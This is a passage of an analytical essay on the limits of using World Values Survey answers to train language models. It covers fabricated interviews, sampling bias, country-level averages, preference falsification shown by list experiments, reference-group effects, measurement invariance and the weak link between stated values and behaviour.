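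Some interviews may never have taken place. An interviewer who is badly paid or afraid of a neighbourhood has a reason to invent them, and can easily do so by copying a real interview and changing a few answers. Noble Kuriakose and Michael Robbins proposed a test for such copies in *Don't Get Duped* (2016). For each respondent, they found the other respondent with the most similar answers and calculated the share of questions on which the two agreed. They counted anyone above 85% as a near duplicate, and treated a survey as suspect if more than 5% of its respondents were near duplicates.

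They based the 85% threshold partly on simulations. In 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 people who answered 100 yes-or-no questions at random, no two people matched on more than 85% of their answers. In decades of data from two respected American surveys, only 35 people matched someone else that closely. The statistician Andrew Gelman describes in *can you trust international surveys* (2016) how they then applied the test to 1,008 surveys from 154 countries, including some from the WVS. Nearly one in five failed. *Comment on "Don't Get Duped"*, a response in their defense, reports that a quarter of surveys failed outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and 4% failed inside it.

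Pew Research Center (2016), which had surveys of its own among those tested, called the one-in-five claim untrue. Its researchers Simmons, Mercer and colleagues (2016) explained why in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys*. Two people who have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions will almost never agree on all 100, but will agree on at least 85 more than 99% of the time. Real questions also often have a majority answer, so respondents match more often than they would if they answered by coin flip. When the researchers let the popularity of answers vary in the simulation, 15% of respondents were near duplicates in the median 60-question survey, and 91% were in the median 20-question survey.

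The test also flagged surveys that nobody suspected of fraud. In four of Pew's American telephone surveys, where supervisors could listen in, between 12% and 39% of respondents were near duplicates. In a survey on religion, 39% of Mormons, 31% of Southern Baptists and 1% of Jews were near duplicates. People in a close-knit religious group hold similar beliefs, so a test that treats similarity as a sign of fraud will flag them most often.

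Robbins replied in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that a flagged survey isn't necessarily fraudulent, and that 85% is not a definitive cutoff. He added that the Arab Barometer, a survey project he directs, had used the test to find a small set of fabricated interviews, and that the test had led another project to discover that it had published the wrong file.

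Given Pew's objections, "one in five" can't be read as an estimate of how many surveys contain fraud, but the Arab Barometer case shows that the test can find real fabrication. Pew's point about short questionnaires applies less to the WVS, which has about 259 opinion questions. When Simmons and colleagues drew questions at random from an American election study, near duplicates almost disappeared once they drew more than 20. With a survey from Lebanon, some remained even at 120. If the test flags a WVS country, that is therefore a reason to check the interview records, but not to delete respondents, because deletion could remove a genuine community whose members agree with each other.

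Earlier studies cited by Simmons and colleagues found that falsified interviews rarely exceed 5% of a large survey. If that share of interviews were copies, they would not change a national average much, since each repeats a real person's answers. They would distort results more in a small subgroup, where five copies of one person's answers could look like a consensus. Developers may miss these copies, because a check for repeated interview numbers, like the one used for WorldValuesBench, does not catch a copy with a new number.

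### Why more respondents don't cure a biased sample

Developers often assume that a large dataset is reliable. Most surveys can't be used to check this, because nobody knows the true answer to the questions they ask. Covid-19 vaccination was an exception, because American health authorities counted the doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with the official count of adults who had received a first dose.

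| Survey | How it found people | Typical number of respondents | Error by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | Facebook's news feed | 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Text messages and email | 75,000 per wave | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | Post, to join a standing panel | 1,000 per wave | 4.2 points |

The smallest survey was by far the most accurate. Its 95% confidence interval contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves, while the intervals of the two large surveys almost never did. The large surveys' tiny margins of error made their wrong estimates look reliable.

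To explain this, Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the difference between a sample average and the population average:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma.$$

Here $N$ is the population size, $n$ is the sample size, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answers in the population. The remaining term, $\rho$, is the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey recorded it. If vaccinated people are more likely to respond, $\rho$ is positive.

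The United States has about 255 million adults, so with 250,000 respondents the middle term is about 32. For a question that splits people roughly in half, $\sigma$ is about 0.5. An error of 17 points then requires a $\rho$ of only about 0.01, a correlation too weak for anyone to notice. Simple random sampling works because it lets $\rho$ differ from zero only by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt{N}$, or 0.00006.

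The same reasoning gives the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. Such a sample has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which is 17 points when $n$ is about 9. Bradley and colleagues estimated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size was under 10 in April 2021.

Education was part of the cause, because the Facebook survey reached too few people without a four-year degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, and did not weight by education. But the Census survey weighted by education and race and was still 14 points off. Its uneven weights produced a design effect of more than 4, which widened its margins of error, yet in most waves even the wider margins did not include the true figure. Axios-Ipsos recruited people from a list of postal addresses and lent tablets to those without internet access. Even before weighting, the education levels in its sample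 were close to those of the population.

A good design doesn't guarantee an accurate result, however. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison in India. The Facebook survey there had about 25,000 respondents a week, 74% of whom had been to college, compared with 13% of adults. It overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average. A telephone survey used a probability sample of about 2,700, and its weighted respondents closely matched the census, but it still overestimated vaccination by 14 points and had a median effective sample size of 9.

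The WVS resembles the smaller surveys in this comparison, because interviewers choose whom to approach and usually go to people's homes. But there is no official count of how many people think divorce is justifiable, so nobody can calculate $\rho$ for that question. The 21 million training examples in WorldValuesBench don't reduce the problem, because adding questions or countries doesn't supply the answers of people the survey missed, such as a Filipino who was out both times the interviewer visited.

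### Whether the country is the right unit

Even a perfect national sample describes a whole country, which may not be the group that matters. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) used International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) data on about 42,000 adults in 29 countries. The survey asked whether people worried that AI would take over many jobs, and how comfortable they would be riding in a driverless car or having a robot operate on them. Differences between countries accounted for only about 5% to 7% of the variation in answers, and the rest was among people in the same country.

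National averages can differ widely even when country explains only 5% to 7% of the variance in individual answers. The share of people who were worried about jobs ranged from about 43% in Finland to 82% in the Philippines. Both can be true because answers to a yes-or-no question vary a great deal from person to person, even when countries differ sharply. Suppose 80% of people agree with a statement in half of all countries and 20% agree in the other half. The variance between countries is $0.3^2 = 0.09$ and the total variance is $0.5^2 = 0.25$, so country explains only 36% of the variance despite the 60-point gap. A share of 5% to 7% does mean that nationality is a poor guide to what an individual thinks.

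It is also unclear how far the result extends to values. Few people have been in a driverless car, and an opinion about one may be less settled than a belief about God or divorce. Unsettled answers add noise, which counts as variation within countries. Of the 29 countries, 19 are European, one is African and none is Latin American, which probably makes the differences between countries look smaller than in the WVS. I would be surprised by a figure as low as 5% on religion and sexual morality, which largely define the axes of the WVS cultural map.

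The share will vary by question, and anyone with the microdata can calculate it before deciding to train a model on country averages.

The ecological fallacy is the mistake of inferring something about individuals from figures about groups, such as averages. In its simplest form, a model learns that 82% of Filipinos worry about AI and jobs, then treats every Filipino user as worried, which will be wrong for nearly one in five of them.

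Country averages also hide how individuals' answers are related. Suppose that in country A 80% of people are religious and 70% oppose divorce, while in country B the figures are 30% and 20%. These averages don't show whether religious people are more likely than others in their country to oppose divorce. In country A, 70% of the religious and 70% of everyone else might oppose it, perhaps because divorced women there have no income. Only individual answers can show whether this is so. A model trained only on the averages might wrongly assume that a secular user from country A approves of divorce.

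### What reaches the model

Developers can add errors when they turn the survey file into training data. The country tables that GESIS publishes for the joint European and World Values Survey data use weights, but a developer who turns every row into a training example and ignores the weights counts every respondent equally. In the Philippines, this would overrepresent the capital region, which supplied 300 of the 1,200 interviews (25%) but has only about 13% of the population. A developer can correct this by multiplying each example's training loss by the respondent's weight.

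Pooling countries raises a similar problem. A country with fewer than two million people needs an effective sample of 1,000, and one the size of China needs only 1,500, so small countries have nearly as much influence on the pooled data as large ones. A model trained on this data without country names learns a mixture of answers that depends on which teams found funding, rather than the answer of the average person or the average country.

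Some developers may sort the data by language, which merges societies that share one. Grouping Spanish speakers would combine Bolivia and Nicaragua with Argentina and Chile. Sorting by language would also divide the Philippines, where Social Weather Stations translated the questionnaire into seven languages, although only Filipino and Cebuano reach the WVS's 15% threshold. A dataset that keeps only the English wording of the questions doesn't show which language a person answered in.

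Survey answers also become outdated. The Philippine interviews took place in December 2019, just before the pandemic, and those in Myanmar ended in March 2020, less than a year before the military seized power. Unless the prompt includes the year of the interview, a model trained on these answers in 2026 may describe people's trust in Myanmar's overthrown government as trust in the current one.

These problems are worst for minorities. About 6% of Filipinos are Muslim and 3% belong to Iglesia ni Cristo, a Philippine church. A proportional sample of 1,200 would contain about 72 Muslims and 36 members of the church, with margins of error of about 12 and 16 percentage points before any design effect. If a prompt asks the model to answer as a Muslim woman under 25 with a degree, the sample might contain one or two such people, or none. The model then fills in her answers from other respondents,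 most of whom are Catholic. Training can narrow the range of answers further.

Web text is not obviously better on any of these counts. It was not sampled from a list of people, it has no response rate or weights, and people who write more count for more. Much like the Facebook survey, it combines an enormous $n$ with an unknown and possibly large $\rho$. The flaws in the WVS, by contrast, are documented, so a developer can reduce the influence of the capital region, tell the model that the data for Myanmar exclude Rakhine, and avoid claims about groups of 24 people. This is a good argument for preferring the WVS, although the Indian telephone poll shows that a probability sample can still be badly wrong.

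The developer can also choose what to learn from a survey. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook surveys were more useful for estimating changes over time and, in the United States, the difference between men and women than for estimating the overall level of vaccination. If a bias affects two groups about equally, it largely cancels out when they are compared. This doesn't always happen, and in March 2021 the two large American surveys ranked the states by vaccination almost as badly as they estimated the totals, though their rankings improved by May. Still, a model's claim that older Filipinos are stricter about divorce than younger ones will often be more reliable than the exact percentage it gives for either group.

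## What respondents' answers measure

The second premise of the argument for survey training is that respondents report values they hold, and that the same answer means the same thing in every country. This premise can fail even if everyone in the sample answers. When a woman says that divorce is never justifiable, the data file records a "1" whether she is stating a conviction, telling the interviewer what she thinks he wants to hear, or using the bottom of the scale where someone elsewhere with the same opinion would choose a number nearer the middle.

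### Politeness, habit and wording

Social desirability bias is the tendency to give the answer others will approve of instead of the true one. Its direction depends on whose approval matters. People may exaggerate how important God is to them in a devout town and play it down in a secular one, so the bias can exaggerate or hide differences between countries. It can also be absent, even on a sensitive subject. Saudi husbands, for example, expressed support for women working about as often when asked directly as when they could do so without revealing their own view.

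The bias also depends on how the survey is conducted. Someone filling in a web form has no interviewer to please, and in wave 7 of the World Values Survey (WVS), Americans typically filled in web forms while Nigerians spoke to an interviewer. Suppose that 30% of people in each of two countries hold an unpopular opinion. If all of them admit it on a web form but a third hide it from an interviewer, the survey will record 30% in the country that used web forms and 20% in the one that used interviewers. Answers can also depend on the interviewer's sex, accent and apparent class. If one interviewer covers a whole village, her effect on people's answers will look like a trait of the village.

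Some people agree with almost any statement, because agreeing is polite or saves effort. This distorts results most when all the statements on a topic are worded in the same direction. *The Index of Emancipative Values* (Sokolov, 2018) describes an index that Christian Welzel built from twelve WVS items to measure how strongly people want to run their own lives. Three items concern gender equality: that men make better political leaders, that education matters more for boys, and that men should come first when jobs are scarce. Anyone who agrees counts as less egalitarian. If 40% of a population truly believe such a statement and one in six of the others agrees anyway, the survey records 50% agreement. Adding an opposing statement would let an analyst spot people who agreed with both.

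People also differ in how much of a scale they use. If $v$ is a person's real position on a scale from 1 to 10 and $s$ is how far they stretch it away from the midpoint, their answer is roughly

$$5.5 + s\,(v - 5.5).$$

Suppose a respondent's view is at 3 on a 1-to-10 scale, and $s$ is how much they stretch their answers away from the midpoint, 5.5. With $s = 1$ they answer 3. With $s = 1.5$ the answer is 1.75, which rounds to 2, and with $s = 0.5$ it is 4.25, which rounds to 4. A country where most people prefer answers near the middle will therefore look more moderate and more united than it is. In *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?* (2002), Heine, Lehman and colleagues list this among the known hazards of comparing cultures, along with mistranslation and unfamiliarity with questionnaires. They think researchers can correct many of these, for instance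 by having a second translator translate questions back into the original language.

People can understand a question differently even when it is translated correctly. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, which uses answers from 60 countries in wave 6, draws on Kirsch and Welzel's finding that in most autocracies where support for democracy is high, the democracy people support mixes free elections and civil rights with features such as military rule or rule by religious leaders. A model trained only on answers about support for democracy would learn that support is high, but not what respondents mean by democracy.

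### Preference falsification

*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports that 94.6% of Chinese respondents in the 2018 WVS said they had a great deal or quite a lot of trust in the national government. Some of them may have been afraid to give another answer. Timur Kuran coined the term "preference falsification" for the way people in autocracies conceal their political opinions under the threat of repression.

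Political scientists use the list experiment to look for it. They split respondents at random into two groups and show one group a short list of harmless items. Each person reports how many items they agree with, but not which ones. The other group gets the same list plus the sensitive item. A respondent's number gives away their view of that item only if they agree with everything or with nothing, so researchers try to choose harmless items that few people would all accept or all reject. Because chance decides who gets which list, both groups should agree with the same number of harmless items on average. The share who hold the sensitive view is then the difference in means,

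$$\hat{\pi} = \bar{Y}_{\text{long list}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{short list}}.$$

Suppose four people with the short list answer 0, 1, 1 and 2, and four with the long list answer 1, 1, 2 and 2. The means are 1 and 1.5, and the difference of 0.5 gives an estimate that half of the respondents hold the sensitive view.

Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, used the method in Russia in early 2015. One of their short lists named three politicians, and the matching long list added Vladimir Putin. In January, people given the short list supported 1.11 politicians on average and those given the long list supported 1.92, which puts support for Putin at 81%. When interviewers asked directly, 86% said they supported him. The difference was well within the margin of error, and the researchers found little sign that people were lying.

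List experiments give respondents more privacy, but their estimates are less precise. With about 1,600 respondents, the direct question had a margin of error of under two points, while the list experiment's was about ten. A list experiment would need more than thirty times as many people to match the direct question's precision.

The researchers repeated the work between 2020 and 2022 and got very different results. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports list estimates of support for Putin that were 9 to 23 points below the direct estimates in 2020 and 2021. Placebo experiments on people whom Russians have little reason to pretend to like, such as Fidel Castro, gave the researchers reason not to conclude that many Russians now hid their opposition.

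| Survey | Person | Direct question | List experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% and 79% |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40% and 44% |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% |
| June 2021 | Putin | 69% | 46% and 48% |
| June 2021 | Leonid Brezhnev, Soviet leader | 61% | 39% |
| June 2021 | Pavel Grudinin, Communist candidate | 30% | 18% |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% |
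| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% |

In March 2021, the list experiment put support for Castro 22 points lower than direct questioning did, and support for Putin 19 to 23 points lower. Respondents seem to undercount as lists get longer, a flaw that researchers call artificial deflation. Lists of statements did no better than lists of politicians. In June 2022, the statement lists lowered estimated support for Putin by 29 points and for Castro by 31.

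The opposition leader Alexei Navalny was the exception, with about a fifth of respondents supporting him in early 2021 whether the question was direct or not. If lists understate everyone's support, more people supported him than admitted it, which would be falsification of the expected kind. Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as he appeared in the polls. This is the simplest reading, but the difference between Putin's gap and Castro's has a margin of error of more than ten points, so a moderate amount of lying could have gone unnoticed. The polling firm had also moved from paper to tablets since 2015, and the researchers don't know whether that affected the results.

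The same method found larger gaps in China. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), ran two online surveys of about 2,000 people each in June and November 2020. Asked directly in June, 94% supported Xi Jinping's leadership, 91% believed that the government worked for the people, and 86% thought China's system of government was the best they could think of. The list experiments put these figures at 65–70%, about 65%, and just over half, respectively. The article gives the average overstatement as 28.5 points in one place and 25.5 in another. Carter and colleagues regard their list estimates as upper bounds on real support, since people who fear online surveillance may be cautious even with a list.

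That holds only if the lists didn't lower the figures, and the main text describes no placebo experiment to test this. If the Chinese lists lowered answers as much as the Russian ones did in 2021, by 12 to 22 points, much of the gap would disappear. But the Russian interviews were face to face, and another team found that lists raised support for Putin in online samples, so we can't simply apply the Russian correction to the Chinese figures.

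Deflation also can't explain another of Carter and colleagues' results, in which the list raised the figure. Only 8% of those who said they wouldn't protest gave fear as their reason, while in the list experiment nearly 40% of respondents were too afraid to protest. Careless answers could have caused this, because people who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four. That difference of 0.5 pulls every estimate towards 50%, and all the Chinese estimates moved in that direction. However, the researchers left out the fastest and slowest tenth of respondents, and the results held when they also excluded inattentive ones. The two questions about protest are not quite comparable either, because the direct version made people choose between fear and support for the government's policies, and someone may feel both. Preference falsification in China is a reasonable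 conclusion, but its size is much less certain than the precise figure of 28.5 points makes it seem.

Wenfang Tang ran a list experiment within the WVS in China in 2012–13. Nicholson and Huang report that it found only 4 points more distrust than the direct question. Carter and colleagues object that some of the experiment's harmless items were easy to check, such as going to a sports match every week, and that respondents in face-to-face surveys sometimes count items on their fingers in front of the interviewer. They also cite a review of 21 studies of authoritarian regimes in which people overstated their support by 14 points on average. Because the estimates range from 4 to nearly 30 points, a developer has no obvious number to subtract from the 94.6%.

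The bias may reverse a comparison between groups. When asked directly, members of China's ethnic minorities seemed more supportive of Xi than the Han majority did, but in list experiments the Han were about 20 points more supportive. Carter and colleagues attribute the reversal to minorities' greater fear of repression. A model trained on the direct answers would learn that minorities are more supportive than the Han, and might tell users so.

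### The reference-group effect

People can be sincere and still give misleading answers, because they compare themselves with the people around them. A 175 cm man will feel tall in a country where the average man is 173 cm, while a 180 cm man will feel short where the average is 183 cm. If both rate their height from "very short" to "very tall", the shorter man gets the higher score. Heine and colleagues call this the reference-group effect.

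Psychologists widely believed that East Asians were more collectivist than North Americans, meaning that they put their group's goals before their own. But of 76 published questionnaire comparisons, 42 supported this belief and 34 contradicted it, a split close to what chance would produce. The researchers wanted to explain this discrepancy. They showed 23 statements from a standard questionnaire to 14 academics who specialised in Japan and had spent an average of over twenty years there. The academics leaned towards the common belief on all 23 statements and were nearly unanimous on 16 of them.

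In the next study, 27 Canadians who had taught in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada filled in the questionnaire three times. One version had no comparison, one asked them to compare themselves with most Japanese people, and one asked them to compare themselves with most North Americans. With no comparison, the expected difference between the groups accounted for about 3% of the variance. This rose to 31% when participants compared themselves with people from the other culture. When they compared themselves with people from their own culture, the difference reversed, and the Canadians scored as more attached to their groups than the Japanese.

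Heine and colleagues reanalysed plain questionnaires from 1,164 Canadians of European or Asian descent and 551 Japanese, nearly all of them students, to rule out the possibility that the comparisons had only reminded people of stereotypes. Canadians of European descent were more independent and less group-minded than those of Asian descent. Japanese people who had lived in the West differed in the same way from those who hadn't. There was no such difference between Canada and Japan as a whole, although people commonly believe it is largest there.

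The Canadians scored higher than the Japanese on both independence and group-mindedness. A stronger habit of agreeing would raise both scores but leave the contrast between them intact, so it can't explain why the contrast was missing. One weakness of the study is that people who choose to live abroad may have been more independent before they left. The differences within each country were also small, at 1% to 4% of the variance.

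A simple formula shows what the effect would do to survey data. Let $v_i$ be a person's real position, $\bar{v}_c$ the average in their country, and $\theta$ the weight they give to comparison with their neighbours. Their answer is

$$A_i = v_i - \theta\,\bar{v}_c,$$

and the average answer in the country is $(1-\theta)\,\bar{v}_c$. When $\theta$ is 0 the survey shows the full difference between countries, and when it is 1 every country has the same average. Differences between two people in the same country don't change at all. A model trained on such answers could describe disagreements within Japan correctly and still make Japan look too much like Canada.

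*What's wrong with the reference group effect in cross-cultural research?* challenges the effect with data from the WVS and the International Social Survey Programme. People in richer countries rated their own social class higher, which would not happen if they compared themselves only with their neighbours. This rules out a $\theta$ of 1 for social class, but any smaller value would still leave a positive correlation, so it doesn't follow that people use the scale in an absolute way. Most people also have some idea of how rich their country is, and probably much less idea of how independent its inhabitants are. Experiments in *How are personality judgments made?* supported the relative view for judgements of personality, whatever form the answer options took.

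Answers to survey questions about concrete acts depend less on whom respondents compare themselves with. Whether someone has signed a petition doesn't depend on how many petitions the neighbours sign. Questions about values may have a further problem, because people may value what they lack. Heine and colleagues mention earlier research in which Singaporean Chinese valued "choosing own goals" more than Americans did, and Americans valued humility more than Chinese people did.

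### Measurement invariance

Researchers can test part of the premise statistically. Measurement invariance is the condition that a set of questions measures the same thing on the same scale in every group compared. The usual test assumes that one hidden value produces a person's answers to several questions:

$$x_{ij} = \tau_{jc} + \lambda_{jc}\,\eta_i + \varepsilon_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the answer of person $i$, in country $c$, to question $j$, and $\eta_i$ is that person's hidden value. The loading $\lambda_{jc}$ is how much the answer changes when the value rises by one unit, the intercept $\tau_{jc}$ is the expected answer when the value is zero, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is random error. *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* explains the three levels of invariance that analysts usually test.

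Configural invariance requires the same questions to measure the same value, with high loadings, in every country. It fails if opinions on divorce correlate with a wish for personal freedom in one country but not in another.

Metric invariance requires equal loadings as well. Analysts can then compare how a value relates to other things, such as age, in different countries.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and comparing countries' averages depends on it. Suppose translators in one country render "justifiable" with a word closer to "forgivable", and this raises everyone's answers by 1.5 points. The average there will be higher by that amount even if people hold the same views as elsewhere.

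Political scientists disagree about how much this matters for the WVS. Alemán and Woods tested its value scales in 2016, including the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map. They concluded that the scales are mostly not comparable, "except among a small number of Western post-industrial societies" (quoted in Sokolov). Sokolov notes that their test of Welzel's newer index covered only four of ten cultural zones, three of them represented by a single country. In his own test of all ten zones, the index failed even configural invariance. In every zone, at least one of the twelve items was barely related to the others or related to them in the wrong direction.

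The index's questions on whether homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable did much better. Answers to the three were correlated in every zone. The questions also passed a looser test, which allows loadings and intercepts to vary a little, across all WVS countries.

Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, reject the assumption that a scale is valid only if its items correlate with each other. They argue that their scales describe societies, not individual personalities, so a weak pattern among individuals doesn't invalidate a strong one among countries. Averaging over a country also removes individual error. They consider the scales formative, meaning that the items make up the value instead of resulting from it. Similarly, a cost-of-living index can combine rent and bread even if their prices move separately. Welzel and Inglehart judge the scales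 by how well they predict outside facts, such as how democratic a country is. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published on his website as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, Welzel complains that the demand for internal coherence leads scholars to throw out measures strongly linked to the things they should predict.

In 2021, Welzel and three colleagues also argued that if nearly everyone in a country chooses the bottom of a scale, the answers vary too little to correlate strongly with anything, so the scale will fail the test even if people understood every question. This is a good objection to applying the tests mechanically. However, *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* points out that some versions of the test are designed for answers in a few ordered categories. Sokolov had used one for nine of the twelve items, and the index still failed.

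The critics are also right that successful prediction doesn't prove that answers are comparable, a point Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*. In wave 7 of the WVS, for example, several of the countries without face-to-face interviews are rich. If people are franker about a subject on the web than in person, their answers will correlate with national wealth partly because of the survey method, and the correlation will look like evidence that the scale is valid.

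Welzel and Inglehart show that country averages contain real information about societies, since scales made of noise would be unlikely to predict institutions so well. The critics show that a difference between two averages may mix values with habits of answering, and that an individual's score need not mean the same thing in two countries. The point about individual scores matters more for survey training, because a developer usually trains on single answers and then asks the model about people. The test also needs several questions about the same value, so nobody can run it on a question that stands alone, such as the one about leisure time.

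### What training keeps

A recorded answer can be written as a sum,

$$A_i = V_i + B_g + e_i,$$

where $V_i$ is the person's value, $B_g$ is the systematic bias that members of their group share on that question, and $e_i$ is random error, such as a misheard word. The average over $n$ people is

$$\bar{A} = \bar{V} + B_g + \bar{e}.$$

The random part of the average answer shrinks as the number of respondents, $n$, grows. If the random part of each answer has a standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale, its typical effect on an average of 1,200 people is $2/\sqrt{1200}$, or 0.06 points. The bias is the same for everyone in the group, so a one-point bias shifts the average by one point however many people are interviewed. A model trained to predict the average answer therefore learns $\bar{V} + B_g$, the group's average value plus its bias.

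A model trained on individual answers or response distributions also learns the spread of the answers, which random error increases. If people's values have a standard deviation of 2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1.5, the answers have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2^2 + 1.5^2} = 2.5$. A model that reproduces the answers perfectly will therefore exaggerate how much people disagree.

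More training can't separate the bias from the value. If every value were one point higher and the bias one point lower, the data would be the same, so the model can't learn from the answers to that question which version is true. Comparisons between groups are reliable only when the groups have the same bias, and the case of the Chinese minorities suggests that they sometimes don't.

The usual tests don't reveal the problem either, and can reward a model for learning the bias. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) lists 25 studies that put survey questions to language models, nine of which rely on the WVS, and its own experiments treat the recorded answers as the truth. In the WVS, 94.6% of Chinese respondents say they trust their government. If that figure is too high by 14 points, the average overstatement, the true figure is 80.6%. A model that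 answers 94.6% would still get a perfect score, while one that answers 80.6% would be marked as 14 points off.

Biases in respondents' answers can be as large as the differences that developers want the model to learn. Libovický rescales WVS answers to between 0 and 1 and finds a mean squared difference of 0.069 between Germany and Iran, or a typical gap of about 0.26 per question. If Carter and colleagues are right about China, respondents there overstated their support for the regime by about the same amount.

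Prompt wording can add another mismatch. To stop models from refusing, Libovický replaced phrases such as "your life" with "human life". A respondent who rated her own life and a model that rates human life in general have answered different questions, even if both choose 7.

### Remedies

Researchers can ask sensitive questions indirectly, as in a list experiment. This produces an estimate for a group but not for any individual, so a developer could use the estimate to correct a response distribution but not a row of microdata. For small groups, the margin of error would usually be larger than the correction. Without a placebo list, the developer might also replace one bias with another.

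Anchoring vignettes address differences in how people use a scale. Suppose a survey asks people to rate how free they are to run their own lives, from 1 to 10, and then to rate a fictional woman whose parents chose her job. A respondent in country A rates herself 6 and the woman 3, while a respondent in country B rates himself 7 and the woman 6. The second respondent's own score is higher, but the first probably feels freer, because she rates herself three points above the woman and he rates himself only one point above. The method assumes that both respondents picture the woman's life in the same way and that each uses the scale the same way for her as for themselves. Developers can't add vignettes to old data because the survey team has to include them in the questionnaire.

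Analysts can statistically correct existing answers if several questions measure the same value. They can drop the worst items, or let some loadings and intercepts differ between countries if at least half of the items have the same ones everywhere. A method called alignment estimates country averages while allowing small differences in all of them. In *Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy*, it gave usable averages for liberal ideas of democracy in 60 countries where the standard tests had not. These methods produce a corrected score on a scale, so a developer who trains on individual questions would still have to turn that score back into answers. If people throughout a country shade their answers to every question in the same direction, the correction will count that as a real difference in values.

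WorldValuesBench uses none of these remedies, and it is unclear whether any developer has trained a model on corrected answers.

An easier precaution is to change the prompt so that the model predicts what people in China told interviewers in 2018, rather than what they believe. The training statement is then true even if the answers were biased. When a user asks whether Chinese people trust their government, the model has at least learned 94.6% as the share who told a stranger that they did.

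## How far stated values predict behaviour

The third premise of the argument for survey training is that people's stated values guide what they do. Social scientists have tested versions of this premise since the 1930s and found that stated values do predict behaviour, but only loosely. People can describe their values honestly to an interviewer and then act against them. The relation is stronger for some values than for others, and stronger for broad patterns of behaviour than for single acts.

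### LaPiere's tour

In 1931 Richard LaPiere, a sociologist at Stanford, toured the United States with two Chinese students (retold in the comic strip *Attitudes vs. Actions*, Fetter-Vorm, 2017). Prejudice against Asians was common, so LaPiere expected hotels and restaurants to turn his companions away. Only one of the 251 they visited did. Six months later he wrote to all of them asking whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 (92%) said no.

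LaPiere published these results in 1934, and they became the standard example of people saying one thing and doing another, but the study has serious flaws. Nearly half of the places never replied. The owner may have answered the letter even where a clerk had checked the students in. The students were well dressed and spoke good English, and LaPiere, who was white, was with them for much of the trip. The clerk could take all this into account, while the owner had to answer about a whole group of people. It is also easier to refuse guests by post than in person.

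LaPiere's figures can't show whether the more prejudiced owners were more likely to refuse, either. Almost everyone served the couple, so there was hardly any variation in conduct for attitudes to predict. He found a gap in overall rates, with 92% saying they would refuse and 0.4% doing so. Such a gap can exist even where answers predict conduct well. For example, if everyone in a town gives half as much to charity as they say people should, their answers still predict who gives the most.

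Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that most psychologists have misread the study. LaPiere understood an attitude as a tendency to act in a certain way. By that definition, the owners showed their real attitude when they served the couple, and the questionnaire failed to measure it. The two readings have much the same consequence for a developer who has only the questionnaire. *The Seminal Contribution of Richard LaPiere's Attitudes vs Actions (1934) Research Study* (2010) notes that the study can't be repeated today, so nobody can settle the matter that way. American law now forbids hotels to refuse guests because of their race.

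### An average correlation of 0.38

Later researchers mostly asked whether people with different attitudes behave differently. *Attitudes and the Prediction of Behavior* (Kraus, 1995) combined 88 studies of attitudes and later behaviour and found an average correlation of 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. If half of a population favours giving blood and half of the population gives it, a correlation of 0.38 means that 69% of those in favour give blood, compared with 31% of the rest. Predictions of whether a person gives blood would then be wrong nearly a third of the time if based on that person's attitude, and half the time if made without knowing it.

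The average conceals large differences. Attitudes predicted behaviour better when people were certain of them, had held them steadily, could call them to mind easily or had formed them through direct experience. Kraus gives the average effect of such conditions as a $q$ of 0.39. This is the difference between two correlations after a transformation that stretches the scale near 1:

$$q = \operatorname{artanh}(r_1) - \operatorname{artanh}(r_2).$$

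The correlation between stated values and behaviour can differ widely, for example 0.53 in one case and 0.20 in another, depending on conditions about which the World Values Survey (WVS) records almost nothing. One respondent may have thought about divorce for years, while another may never have considered it until the interviewer asked. If both answer 1, a model receives the same training target.

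Kraus also reports higher correlations in studies that relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour. Some of the relation may therefore be artificial, since a person who exaggerates an attitude may also exaggerate the matching behaviour.

A larger review, *Which behaviors do attitudes predict* (2005), covered 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behaviour when the behaviour was of average difficulty and social pressure was average. The correlation was weaker when the behaviour was more difficult or the pressure was stronger. An earlier review, *Attitudes and behavior*, found that the relation in most studies was too large to ignore but too small for answers to serve as "mechanical substitutes for behavioral measures". A model that used survey answers alone to predict what people will do would be treating them as such substitutes.

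### Which values show in what people do

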